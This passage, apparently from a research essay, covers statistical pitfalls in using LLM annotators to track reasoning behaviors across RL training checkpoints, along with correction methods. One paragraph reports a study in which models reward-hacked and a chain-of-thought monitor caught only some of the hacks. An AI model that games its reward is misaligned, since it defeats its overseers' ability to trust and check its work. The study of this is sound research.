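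The number of checks more than doubles, but the density rises by only an eighth, and it could never exceed 10 however many checks the model added. A regression that controls for length does even worse. The number of checks is always (length − 200) / 100, so length explains all of the variation and the estimated effect of training is zero.

Some real runs may resemble this example. In three of the models that Zeng and colleagues trained, the share of responses with verification and enumeration rose closely with response length. But longer responses are more likely to contain a given behavior anyway, so this pattern doesn't show that checking made the responses longer. In most of their Qwen2.5 models, length grew without a rise in such behaviors.

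Responses can also grow longer for reasons unrelated to checking. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) traced an early jump in response length to the penalty for wrong answers. The penalty lowered the probability of every token in those answers, including the one that ends the response, so the model tended to keep writing after it had given its answer. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) rewarded longer reasoning and found that later growth in length tended to coincide with more repetitive, cyclic steps.

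The best way to settle the question is to measure what the added text contains. An annotator can mark where each check begins and ends, and a script can then divide the tokens into checking, other reasoning, repetition and text after the answer. If a trace grows by 1,000 tokens and 900 of them are enacted checks, the rise in the raw count is the result to report and shouldn't be removed by normalizing for length. If only 50 are, something other than checking explains most of the growth.

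Researchers can also report checks per problem, or the share of intermediate results that the model tests. Writing more filler doesn't change either denominator.

### Truncation, repetition and tool output

Zeng and colleagues tracked the share of responses cut off by the token limit (the *clip ratio*) and the average length of responses that stopped normally. The clip ratio stayed below 5% for most of their models but was high for Mistral-7B-v0.1, whose outputs were incoherent.

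*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* reports that in one run with an 8,192-token limit, over 45% of training responses hit the limit at first, and more than 10% still did after 200 steps. If every response ended with a check unless the limit cut it off, the measured share of responses with a final check would rise from 55% to 90% as the share hitting the limit fell from 45% to 10%.

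Excluding truncated traces doesn't solve this, because it removes the longest attempts, often on the hardest problems. Sometimes it would remove almost all the traces. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports an average response length of 32,000 tokens on AIME problems at step 40 of a Qwen3-1.7B run. The limit was 32,768, so at most about 5% of those responses were shorter than half the limit. A higher limit or an explicit "unfinished" category would be better.

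Repetition inflates counts more directly. If a model makes two real checks and then repeats the second one 50 times in a loop, a simple count gives 52. Dividing the count by response length doesn't fix this, because the resulting density approaches that of the loop as the loop gets longer. A script can flag repeated text before labeling, but it shouldn't delete every repeated calculation, because a model may recompute something for a good reason.

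In tool-use traces, tool output may make up much of the length. Suppose an agent writes 2,000 tokens containing 4 checks and receives 2,000 tokens of tool output, for a rate of 1 check per 1,000 tokens of trace. If a later version writes the same text but opens longer web pages and receives 18,000 tokens, the rate falls to 0.2. If only the model's own tokens are counted, the rate is 2 per 1,000 in both cases.

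The annotator still has to read the observations to judge what the model did with them. Jin and colleagues, for example, joined the model's outputs and the search results into one text for labeling. Including observations can make the input very long. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected raw agent logs averaging about 287,000 tokens on web research tasks and 617,000 on software tasks. Three of the eight models they tested as annotators couldn't accept inputs as long as the software logs.

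### Do annotators miss more in long traces?

Most of the evidence comes from error-finding tasks and suggests that models perform worse on longer inputs. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) found that performance dropped markedly once the reasoning reached 4,000 to 7,000 tokens. In *TRAIL*, the correlation between input length and accuracy at locating errors was −0.38.

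Newer models haven't removed the problem. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) found that seven models were, on average, worse at identifying the decisive error in longer agent traces. *DeFA* (2026), a method for finding the step that caused a failure, was right for 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps but 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps.

Part of that decline occurs because finding one step among 100 is harder than finding one among 20, even for an equally careful reader. *TRAJDEBUG* found an average of 7.6 errors per failed trace, only one of which was decisive. Longer traces had more errors, so there were more that a reader could mistake for the decisive one.

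Labeling every step is closer to what a behavior annotator does. On the longest quarter of the rollouts in *AgentProcessBench*, models' accuracy at labeling individual steps fell by 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points, and their accuracy at finding the first error fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points. But length may not be the only cause. Failed rollouts were longer than successful ones in three of the four datasets, and the models tended to label steps as correct too readily, which lowers accuracy more when more steps are wrong.

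Adding up labels is difficult too. In *Oolong*, Bertsch and Pratapa (2025) asked models to analyze many pieces of text and combine the results, and even the leading models of the time struggled at moderate lengths. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) had models count up to 20 items hidden in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Letting the models reason first improved accuracy by 28 to 63 points, but accuracy still fell when a long passage contained many items. An annotator that reports a total, as in Gandhi and colleagues' pipeline, faces a similar task. Having the annotator extract each instance and a script count them is safer.

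A model asked for many labels at once may also return a list that a script can't parse. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), such replies became much more common above 200 items per prompt and reached nearly 30% at 2,000. Some pipelines cap input length, but this changes the sample. Wang and colleagues note that a length cap skewed one part of their collection toward short traces.

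A better solution is to keep the amount of text per request constant. Feng, Kempe and colleagues split each trace into chunks and had Llama 4 Maverick label one chunk at a time, with the five chunks before and after it as context. Its labels agreed with human ones 90% of the time. Requests are then about as long for a late checkpoint as for an early one, though the annotator may not recognize when a chunk checks a result from 50 chunks earlier. The number of false labels still grows with the number of chunks, as the formula predicts.

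None of these studies measured how the annotator's sensitivity to verification or backtracking changes with response length. Researchers could test this by taking 100 checks that people have confirmed and having the annotator label each one twice, once in a short excerpt and once in the full trace. If it finds 90 in the excerpts and 70 in the full traces, it misses more checks when the text is longer, and longer responses alone could lower the measured rate of checking.

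## Can an annotator whose errors change during training create a false trend?

An annotator whose errors change during training can report that a behavior has nearly doubled when the model's behavior hasn't changed. This happens if later traces lead the annotator to find a larger share of the true instances, falsely label more passages, or both. The size of the false trend depends on the annotator's sensitivity and specificity.

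### The observed rate

Suppose a share *p* of traces contains a behavior. The annotator correctly labels some of these traces and falsely labels some of the others, so

observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

Here is an invented example with 1,000 traces from each of two checkpoints:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Traces that contain verification | 200 | 200 |
| Sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.90 |
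| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Correct labels | 120 | 180 |
| False labels | 40 | 120 |
| Observed rate | 16% | 30% |

The true rate is 20% at both checkpoints, but the measured rate rises by 14 points. Six of these points come from checks that the annotator used to miss, and eight come from additional false labels. Someone who tested the annotator only on known examples of verification would see its score rise from 60% to 90% and might conclude that the later labels are more trustworthy.

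Error bars wouldn't reveal the problem, because they reflect only sampling error. With 1,000 independent traces per checkpoint, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points, so a 14-point rise looks like overwhelming evidence of a trend. Labeling more traces would shrink the error bars without correcting the annotator's errors.

### Constant errors and changing errors

If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the annotator shrinks the trend by a fixed factor:

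observed change = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true change.

With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, the measured change is 0.7 times the true change. A true rise from 20% to 40% appears as a rise from 24% to 38%. The measured trend is smaller than the true one but has the same direction, as long as the annotator is better than random.

If the error rates change, the formula needs more terms. Writing Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, with 1 for the early checkpoint and 2 for the late one,

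observed change = (Se₁ + Sp₁ − 1)(p₂ − p₁) + (Se₂ − Se₁)p₂ + (Sp₁ − Sp₂)(1 − p₂).

The part that contains p₂ − p₁ is the shrunken true trend. The rest comes from the annotator and can be large even if the true rate never moves. Depending on its size and sign, it can invent a trend, hide one or reverse one:

| Result | True rate | Early Se / Sp | Late Se / Sp | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
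| invented rise | 20% → 20% | 0.60 / 0.95 | 0.90 / 0.85 | 16% → 30% |
| hidden rise | 20% → 40% | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.90 | 26% → 26% |
| reversed rise | 20% → 40% | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.40 / 0.95 | 26% → 19% |

An imperfect measure supports valid comparisons only if its errors are similar in all the conditions, which takes hand labels to establish. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) measures backtracking by counting phrases such as "wait", "actually" and "instead". The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the list against hand labels, so it uses the counts only to compare conditions. That is more careful than treating every match as a real revision, but it still assumes that the errors are similar across conditions. The researchers fixed the list before running their interventions, which prevents them from choosing words that fit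 the results but doesn't make the errors equal.

### Small false-label rates and rare behaviors

Many behaviors are rare when each label covers a short passage. *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* found backtracking in 3% to 10% of reasoning chunks. The table shows what an annotator with a sensitivity of 0.80 would report at each end of that range.

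| True share of chunks | Observed, specificity 0.99 | Observed, specificity 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.4% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 8.9% | 10.7% |

A two-point drop in specificity raises the observed rate by 58% in the top row and 20% in the bottom row. After the drop, more than half of the positive labels in the top row are false. That row has 97 chunks without backtracking for every 3 with it, so losing one point of specificity raises the observed rate as much as gaining 32 points of sensitivity.

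The 3% to 10% also comes from an automated annotation pipeline, so it may include false labels of its own.

Some detectors do much worse than the annotator in this table. The same paper trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states, to detect backtracking or predict it one step ahead. They caught at most 47% of the backtracking at a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of other chunks. If 50 of 1,000 chunks backtracked, a probe with those rates would flag about 24 chunks correctly and 48 falsely.

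The chance of at least one false label grows with the number of responses per question, as it does with the number of segments in a long trace. Liu and colleagues sampled eight responses per question and counted a question as showing self-reflection if at least one response did. If the annotator falsely finds self-reflection in 5% of the responses that have none, and its errors are independent, it will mark about 34% of the questions on which the model never reflected.

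### Why the error rates change with the model's style

An annotator can apply the same rule throughout training and still have a different sensitivity at each checkpoint. Its overall sensitivity is an average over the ways the trained model expresses a behavior, weighted by how often each occurs, and training changes those frequencies. Suppose the annotator finds 95% of the checks that the model announces and 40% of those it doesn't. If the model announces 30% of its checks early in training and 80% later, the annotator's sensitivity rises from about 57% to 84%.

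How much a model's phrasing affects its labels depends on how the behavior is defined. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) defines reflection for its annotator as a step that both checks earlier reasoning and states uncertainty. "Substituting back gives 25, as required" is a check, but it expresses no doubt. A model that learned to word its checks more confidently could therefore get fewer reflection labels without checking less. GPT-5 and GPT-4o gave the same label about 94% of the time, but both used this definition, so their agreement doesn't rule out the problem.

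Keyword counts depend on phrasing even more directly. *ReflCtrl* (2025) compared keyword matches with labels from Qwen3-32B in 1,000 traces. The keywords missed phrases such as "Hold on, is that right?" and sometimes matched several times within one stretch of reflection. If a model starts to write "wait" three times per reflection instead of once, the count of matches triples even if the model reflects no more often. In *From Emergence to Control*, "wait" made up nearly all the matches, so the count could fall if a model came to prefer a word outside the list.

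Incoherent early outputs cause a different problem, because it isn't clear what the annotator should do with them. The prompt from Liu and colleagues puts off-topic, incoherent and overly repetitive responses in a category of their own. This spares the annotator from looking for self-reflection in nonsense, but researchers still have to decide whether those responses belong in the denominator. In this invented example, they make the difference between a rise and no change:

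| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent responses | 40 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Coherent responses with self-reflection | 12 of 60 | 19 of 95 |
| Share of all responses | 12% | 19% |
| Share of coherent responses | 20% | 20% |

Mixed-language outputs, like those of Mistral-7B-v0.1, can also lower the annotator's sensitivity. If all the examples in the annotator's prompt are in English, it may miss a check that the model writes partly in another language.

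Formatting can raise or lower the annotator's error rates. A heading such as "Check" makes it easier for the annotator to find a real check, but also easier to mistake an ordinary calculation for one. Training doesn't always make responses better formatted. Liu and colleagues found more unformatted responses from DeepSeek-R1-Zero than from its base model.

A falling curve can mislead for the same reasons. *AALC* (2025) trained models to give shorter answers and used GPT-4o to track backtracking, verification, subgoal setting and enumeration. All four became less frequent as the responses got shorter, and *AALC* concludes that the training mainly removed redundant reasoning. That may be right, but all four labels could also have become less frequent because GPT-4o missed more of the behaviors when they were written briefly. For example, a model that replaces "Let me verify this by substituting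 x = 6" with "3·6 + 7 = 25" still checks its answer, but an annotator is more likely to overlook the short version.

Requiring two detectors to agree doesn't necessarily prevent a false trend. Liu and colleagues cross-checked keyword matches against GPT-4o-mini's labels so that each method could filter out the other's false positives. If the keywords catch 50% of true cases, the annotator catches 80%, and their errors are independent, the combined method catches 40%. If the model's vocabulary then changes so that the keywords catch only 20%, the combined method catches 16%. Cross-checking removes many false labels, but the combined detection rate is as sensitive to vocabulary as the keyword rate.

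### Checks that no longer use words

Gandhi and colleagues report the clearest published case of a change in style. Their Qwen model stopped commenting on its Countdown attempts late in training. Their annotator identified verification by looking for text that compares a result with the solution criteria.

Here are two invented attempts at the puzzle with the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target 32:

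| With comments | Without comments |
|---|---|
| 30 + 25 + 3 − 4 is 54, which is too high. | 30 + 25 + 3 − 4 = 54 |
| 30 − 25 + 3 + 4 is 12, which is too low. | 30 − 25 + 3 + 4 = 12 |
| (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 is 32, which is the target. | (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32 |

Both attempts reject the same two candidates and stop at the same solution. An annotator would probably find three verifications in the left attempt but might find none in the right one. If the model shifted from the left style to the right during training, the number of labeled verifications could fall to zero even though the model still tested as many candidates.

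Such a decline would be accurate if the curve is supposed to measure written comparisons, but badly wrong if it is supposed to measure whether the model tests its candidates.

On Countdown, researchers could use a script instead of an annotator to test whether the model compares its results with the target. The script can extract every candidate, compute its value and record whether the model continued after a wrong one and stopped after a right one. If the model reliably does both, it must be making the comparison somehow, even if it never writes it down. Most tasks can't be tested this easily, because their intermediate results have no single target to match.

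Some models reason in their internal states instead of in text, so an annotator has nothing to read. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies one such model and counts a backtrack when the model favors one answer for at least three steps, later favors another for at least three steps, and finally gives the second answer. This happened in 32% of instances. In 72% of these backtracks, the abandoned answer was the wrong option that most resembled the question, compared with 25% expected by chance, so the changes were not random. An annotator that reads text would have a sensitivity of zero for these backtracks. Models that write out their reasoning are a less extreme case, but they can also switch answers without writing it down.

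### Flat keyword counts and rising GPT-4o labels

In SimpleRL-Zoo, keyword counts stayed almost flat as DeepSeek-Math-7B trained, while the behaviors that GPT-4o labeled became much more common. Zeng and colleagues concluded that keywords miss real changes in reasoning.

Their three examples only partly support this. Of the two discussed earlier, the response to the angle problem contains no check, while the response that multiplies out two factors does contain one that the keywords miss. They also say that the backtracking in a third response contains none of the keywords, but it includes "Let's try again", and "try again" is on their list.

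They also reviewed only behaviors that GPT-4o had recorded, so their reading can't show whether its sensitivity changed during training.

The rival explanation is that GPT-4o's effective threshold changed. GPT-4o and its prompt stayed the same, but later responses may have contained more passages that looked enough like verification for GPT-4o to label them as such. Responses did grow from around 300 tokens to more than 1,200. Suppose GPT-4o has a 1% chance of falsely labeling any 50-token passage. The share of responses without verification that get a false label then rises from 6% to 21%. If 15% of responses contain verification throughout training and GPT-4o detects 80% of those, the observed rate rises from 17% to 30%.

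This would explain much of the rise but not all of it, since verification and enumeration grew three- to fourfold. The threshold explanation could account for the whole rise only if the false-label rate climbed further or sensitivity also improved.

Some of the increase is almost certainly real. The base model responded to a question about the angle between two lines by writing that it wasn't sure what "the set of points" meant or whether this was "just a math problem". A response like that has no cases to enumerate and no result to verify. But as with Mistral-Small-24B, part of the increase may only show that the model learned to write out a solution.

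The prompt also affects the threshold. Zeng and colleagues encouraged GPT-4o to look for beneficial behaviors, whereas *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) included the sentence "We expect that only 10% of solutions will contain backtracking" in its backtracking prompt. That sentence probably makes the annotator require stronger evidence before it labels a solution as backtracking. It could also distort a training curve, because an expectation of 10% may be about right for one checkpoint and cause the annotator to undercount at another.

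### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The two explanations predict different results in tests that researchers could run on saved traces:

| Test | If keywords miss real behavior | If GPT-4o's threshold moved |
|---|---|---|
| People label random traces from both checkpoints without knowing which is which | The human rate rises about as much as GPT-4o's | The human rate rises much less |
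| An editor rewrites early traces in the late style without adding any checks | GPT-4o's labels hardly change | GPT-4o adds labels |
| Researchers add "let's check" and similar phrases to the keyword list | The keyword curve rises, and most matches introduce real checks | Any new matches mostly introduce ordinary calculation |

Human labels are the most direct evidence because they give GPT-4o's sensitivity and specificity at each checkpoint, which researchers also need to correct the curve. The sample has to include traces that GPT-4o left unlabeled. The share of GPT-4o's labels that are correct isn't enough, because it also depends on how common the behavior is. If sensitivity stays at 0.80 and specificity at 0.90, that share rises from 67% to 84% when the true rate rises from 20% to 40%.

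The rewriting test measures the effect of style. If GPT-4o labels 15 of 100 early traces as verification and 27 of the same traces after rewriting, the new style alone raised the measured rate by 12 percentage points. A language model could do the rewriting, but someone would have to confirm that it didn't add or remove any checks.

Both explanations could be partly right, for example if the rate from human labels rose from 10% to 20% while the rate from GPT-4o's labels rose from 12% to 40%.

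### Has anyone measured accuracy by checkpoint?

No published study appears to compare a behavior annotator with people separately at each checkpoint and report how its sensitivity and specificity change. So although the effect described here has been shown to be possible, nobody knows how large it is in real training runs.

The nearest evidence comes from *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), which used GPT-4o to label changes of strategy within a trace, called reasoning shifts, in over a million traces from Qwen2.5 and Llama models. For one 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the paper used five differently worded prompts to label 500 math traces from each of four training stages and measured how well the resulting labels agreed.

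| Stage | Raw agreement | Mean kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 98.3% | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.78 |
| step 500 | 98.6% | 0.76 | 0.61 to 0.86 |
| step 1,000 | 98.8% | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| end of training | 98.8% | 0.72 | 0.53 to 0.85 |

The intervals overlap so much that these figures show no clear change. Judging from raw agreement and kappa, each prompt labeled only about 11 to 15 of the 500 traces as shifts, so the intervals are wide. More importantly, the table measures consistency, not accuracy, since GPT-4o could miss the same shift with all five prompts. The trained model's accuracy on these problems rose only from 31% to 35%, so its style may have changed less than in runs with larger gains.

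They compared GPT-4o's labels with people's on 20 traces, and GPT-4o matched the majority label on 18. They didn't divide the sample by checkpoint, and 20 traces would be too few for that to be very useful.

The paper's main result is that shifts are rare, at about 6.3% of traces, and don't become more common with training. The labeling procedure is deliberately conservative. It requires both an explicit cue such as "wait" and a real change in the plan, and it records "no shift" whenever GPT-4o's answer is invalid or uncertain. This should keep specificity high, which makes a false rise less likely. But sensitivity then depends on the wording of the traces, so the flat trend applies only to shifts marked by an explicit cue.

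To test this, people read 100 responses that contained no cue words and found no shifts. This result is useful but not conclusive, because finding none in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, and GPT-4o labeled shifts in only 2.65% of this model's math traces. The procedure could therefore be missing about as many shifts as it finds.

The crossword task's instructions told the model to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" after a failed check. Training can change how well the model follows this instruction, which partly determines the chance that a shift in this task gets a label.

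*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) measures this more directly, though for a different label, reward hacking. Yan and Hewitt used programs to determine which outputs were hacks. A monitor reading the models' reasoning caught 18% of the hacks on average after ordinary training and 85% after training that led the models to describe their reward. The monitor was the same in both cases, so the difference came from what the models did and wrote.

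## How can a trend be corrected for annotator error?

To correct a trend, researchers need people to label a random sample of traces from each checkpoint. Comparing these labels with the annotator model's shows how the model errs at that checkpoint. One correction uses the comparison to estimate the model's sensitivity and specificity, and another adds the average difference (human label minus model label) to the observed rate. Either can remove a false trend, but only if researchers draw the sample properly.

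### Drawing the audit sample

Researchers should draw traces at random from every checkpoint they want to correct, regardless of the annotator's labels. People then label these traces with the annotator's codebook. They shouldn't see the annotator's labels or know which checkpoint a trace comes from, since either could bias their own labels.

Human labelers should get the traces from all checkpoints in one shuffled list. They may become stricter or more lenient as they work, and if they went through the checkpoints in order, that drift would look like a change in the model. Even with shuffling, labelers may recognize a late checkpoint by its longer or better-formatted traces. Researchers can check for this by asking them to guess which checkpoint some of the traces came from.

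*BiasTrace* (2026), which labels reasoning behaviors linked to biased answers, included an audit of a practical size, in which two people independently labeled 100 reasoning traces. The researchers used some of the human labels to choose an annotator model and prompt, and held out the rest to test them. They dropped two labels with a kappa below 0.3. To correct a training curve, they would have needed a similar human-labeled sample from each checkpoint.

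Auditing only the traces that the annotator labeled as positive can leave a false trend in place. In the earlier example of two invented checkpoints, the true rate of verification is 20% at both, but the annotator reports 16% at the early checkpoint and 30% at the late one. People reviewing the positive labels would confirm 75% of the early ones and 60% of the late ones. Multiplying the reported rates by these shares gives 12% and 18%. The false rise remains because the annotator missed verification in 80 of every 1,000 early traces but only 20 of every 1,000 late ones.

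### Correcting with sensitivity and specificity

The Rogan-Gladen correction, first used for medical screening tests, works backward from the observed rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the early checkpoint, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95, this gives (0.16 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.11 / 0.55, or 20%. For the late one, with 0.90 and 0.85, it gives 0.15 / 0.75, also 20%. The false trend disappears, but only because each checkpoint has its own error rates:

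| Error rates used | Early | Late | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| each checkpoint's own | 20% | 20% | none |
| pooled (0.75 and 0.90) | 9% | 31% | +22 points |
| the late checkpoint's for both | 1% | 20% | +19 points |
| the early checkpoint's for both | 20% | 45% | +25 points |

All three shortcuts produce a false trend larger than the uncorrected 14 points. A shared correction subtracts the same amount from both rates and divides both by the same number, which is below 1 for any imperfect annotator. With the pooled values, that number is 0.65, so the correction multiplies the observed change by about 1.5. Auditing only the final checkpoint is therefore worse in this example than leaving the curve uncorrected.

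Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data. He compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, using another language model to judge whether their answers were correct. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge, however, Gemma appeared 12.7 points less accurate in the raw labels and 33 points less accurate after a Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates (95% interval: 19 to 49). The study compared different models on correctness, but the same problem could arise between two checkpoints whose traces differ in style.

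Fiedler recommends comparing sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's *J*, between models before sharing a correction. For biology with Mistral Large, *J* was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, a clear sign that sharing was unsafe. He also points out that similar values don't make sharing safe. Suppose sensitivity rises from 0.70 to 0.80 while specificity falls from 0.90 to 0.80. *J* stays at 0.60, but with a true rate of 20%, the observed rate rises from 22% to 32%. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately for each checkpoint is better.

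### Adding the average difference

The other approach doesn't require sensitivity or specificity. It counts each label as 1 or 0 and computes

corrected rate = average model label over all traces + average of (human label − model label) over the audit sample.

This is the simplest form of *prediction-powered inference*. The paper that introduced the method, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), calls the added term a rectifier. Suppose the annotator labels 1,000 traces from each of the two checkpoints and people label a random 200 of each. If the audit sample happens to match the true error rates exactly, it looks like this:

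| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| person and annotator both find verification | 24 | 36 |
| only the person finds it | 16 | 4 |
| only the annotator finds it | 8 | 24 |
| neither finds it | 152 | 136 |
| average human − model difference | +4 points | −10 points |
| observed rate | 16% | 30% |
| corrected rate | 20% | 20% |

*Design-based supervised learning* works similarly but can also use features of the trace, such as its length. It first trains a small model on the audited traces to predict the human label from the annotator's label and these features. It predicts each trace's label with a model trained on other traces, so that no prediction is tested on the data that produced it. Then it uses the human labels to correct the predictions, weighting each correction by 1 divided by the trace's chance of being selected for the audit.

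Suppose the prediction for a trace is 0.3, the trace had a 20% chance of selection, and a person found verification in it. The trace then counts as 0.3 + (1 − 0.3) / 0.2 = 3.8. An unselected trace with the same prediction counts as 0.3. The value 3.8 makes no sense for a single trace, but the average over many traces is right because the selected traces also represent the ones nobody read.

Neither method assumes anything about how the annotator errs. Egami and Shin (2026) explain in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* that the main requirement of design-based supervised learning is that researchers control the sampling and know each item's chance of selection. Every trace must have a nonzero chance of being selected. Both methods also treat the human labels as correct, and *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), which introduced design-based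 supervised learning, warns that errors in those labels can affect the results.

The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes instead that the annotator's error rates are the same in the audit sample and the full set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that, under this assumption, the correction still works if the behavior is more common in the audit sample than in the full set. The difference method does not work in that case. This makes Rogan-Gladen attractive for reusing old human labels, but researchers can't count on error rates staying the same between checkpoints.

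### How precise is the corrected trend?

With *n* audited traces out of *N*, the standard error of a corrected rate *p* under the difference method is

SE = √[p(1 − p)/N + (1 − n/N) × s²/n],

where *s*² is the variance of the human − model differences. The first part would remain even if people had labeled all *N* traces. The second part arises because they labeled only *n* of them.

In the example, *s*² is 0.118 early and 0.130 late, so the standard errors are 2.5 and 2.6 percentage points. The corrected change is 0, with a 95% interval from −7.1 to +7.1 points. The interval excludes the 14-point rise measured from the raw labels, but a real rise of 5 points is still possible.

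The same audit gives these results with other methods:

| Method | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| raw model labels | +14 points | ±3.6 |
| the 200 human labels from each checkpoint alone | 0 | ±7.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | 0 | about ±11 |
| average difference | 0 | ±7.1 |
| average difference with a tuned weight | 0 | ±6.5 |

The raw labels give the narrowest interval, but their estimate is wrong. Rogan-Gladen gives the widest because it divides by 0.55 or 0.75, which magnifies any error in the estimates. The tuned weight comes from *PPI++* (2023), which reduces the influence of the model labels when they are poor. A weight of 0 would use only the human labels, and the best weights here are about 0.65 early and 0.57 late.

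The 2,000 model labels improve the precision only a little. The annotator mislabels about 12% of the early traces and 14% of the late ones, so most of the information still has to come from human labels. Lee and colleagues' formulas imply that, at a true rate of 20%, an annotator with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to exceed about 89% for Rogan-Gladen to beat human labels alone, even with unlimited model labels. They tested seven judges on one set of human preferences, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone at any true rate.

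At five minutes per trace, labeling 200 traces from each of two checkpoints takes about 33 hours. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points with the plain difference method would take about 430 traces per checkpoint, or 72 hours in total. A curve with ten checkpoints would take 167 hours at 200 traces each, so a small team may have to plot fewer points.

An audit's precision depends mainly on the number of labels, so the suggestion in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) to label 5–10% of a corpus can mislead. Five percent is 50 traces out of 1,000 but 50,000 out of a million. An example from Lee and colleagues, where about 200 human labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, can also mislead. The observed rate in that example equals the judge's false-positive rate, so the corrected rate is zero and the method cuts off the negative half of the interval.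 With the same judge and an observed rate of 50%, 200 labels would give an interval about 21 points wide. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for choosing a sample size based on how informative the model labels are.

The intervals above also treat all traces as independent, but traces from the same problem can be similar. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to judge whether each of 594,690 steps in solutions to math problems was sound. Allowing for the similarity of steps from the same problem made the standard errors in its regressions 3 to 3.5 times as large. To account for this similarity, researchers can estimate the audit's uncertainty by resampling whole problems, as Zhou and colleagues did, while keeping each problem's early and late traces together.

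### How often do uncorrected labels change a conclusion?

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test so far in *Large Language Model Hacking*, using political and social science texts rather than reasoning traces. They had 18 language models produce 13 million labels for 37 published annotation tasks. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as the manifestos of two parties, once with human labels and once with model labels. Comparing rollouts from two checkpoints is the same kind of analysis.

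They report that model labels led to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases for the best models and 50% for the smallest. These figures give equal weight to comparisons with and without a true difference. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the comparisons where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels showed a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4%. When GPT-4o's labels showed the difference in the right direction, its size was off by 41% on average.

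Some of these disagreements are less serious than they sound. The study counts a difference as real if it is statistically significant with human labels, so a tiny change in the data can turn a borderline result into an "error". Mistakes were most common near the significance threshold, but they also occurred for clear differences, and good labeling accuracy didn't prevent them. In one task, some configurations had an F1 score of 93% and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. High agreement between people on a task didn't predict fewer wrong conclusions either.

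The result also depends on the choice of annotator model and prompt. For 94% of the comparisons with no true difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Researchers who try several prompts and keep the one with the most interesting curve could therefore create a trend without intending to. They should choose the prompt before plotting any results, or report the results from every prompt they tried.

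Without correction, false positives occurred in 30% to 38% of comparisons where no difference existed. One correction method reduced this to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrected analyses missed true differences more often than analyses that simply mixed human and model labels, by up to 60 percentage points. On average, using 1,000 human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions than any method that used model labels, though about 20% of conclusions were still wrong.

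Murugaboopathy and colleagues seem to find the opposite. With 200 human labels, design-based supervised learning reduced the error in their estimates to about a seventh of the error from human labels alone. This is probably because they estimated the effects of nine features at once, for which 200 labels are far too few. The advantage had disappeared by about 1,200 labels. A behavior curve requires only one rate per checkpoint, so Baumann and colleagues' results are likely the better guide.

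*LUCID* provides direct evidence that annotator errors on reasoning traces are far from random. GPT-5-mini was too strict overall and underestimated the share of sound verification steps by 11.9 points. In the last fifth of a trace, it judged 59.9% of steps sound, while humans judged 92.1% sound. In the first fifth, it was slightly too lenient. If training changes how many steps are verification steps or how long the steps are, the annotator's overall error rate will also change.

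Murugaboopathy and colleagues also told GPT-5-mini about its bias and asked it to judge new steps. The gap between its overall rate and the human rate fell from 7.8 points to 0.9. But accuracy on a sample with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%, so the feedback mainly made the annotator more lenient. Giving the annotator different feedback at each checkpoint of a training run would change the labeling method along with the model, whereas correcting the rates afterward keeps the annotator fixed.

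Fiedler's reporting advice applies to behavior curves with little change. A paper should state whether its rates are raw or corrected, which correction it used, and how many human labels came from each checkpoint. It should also give the annotator's sensitivity and specificity with intervals, and say which sources of uncertainty the error bars cover. If the annotator performs poorly or its errors differ greatly between checkpoints, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim instead of searching for the correction that gives the most favorable result.

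### Choosing which traces people should read

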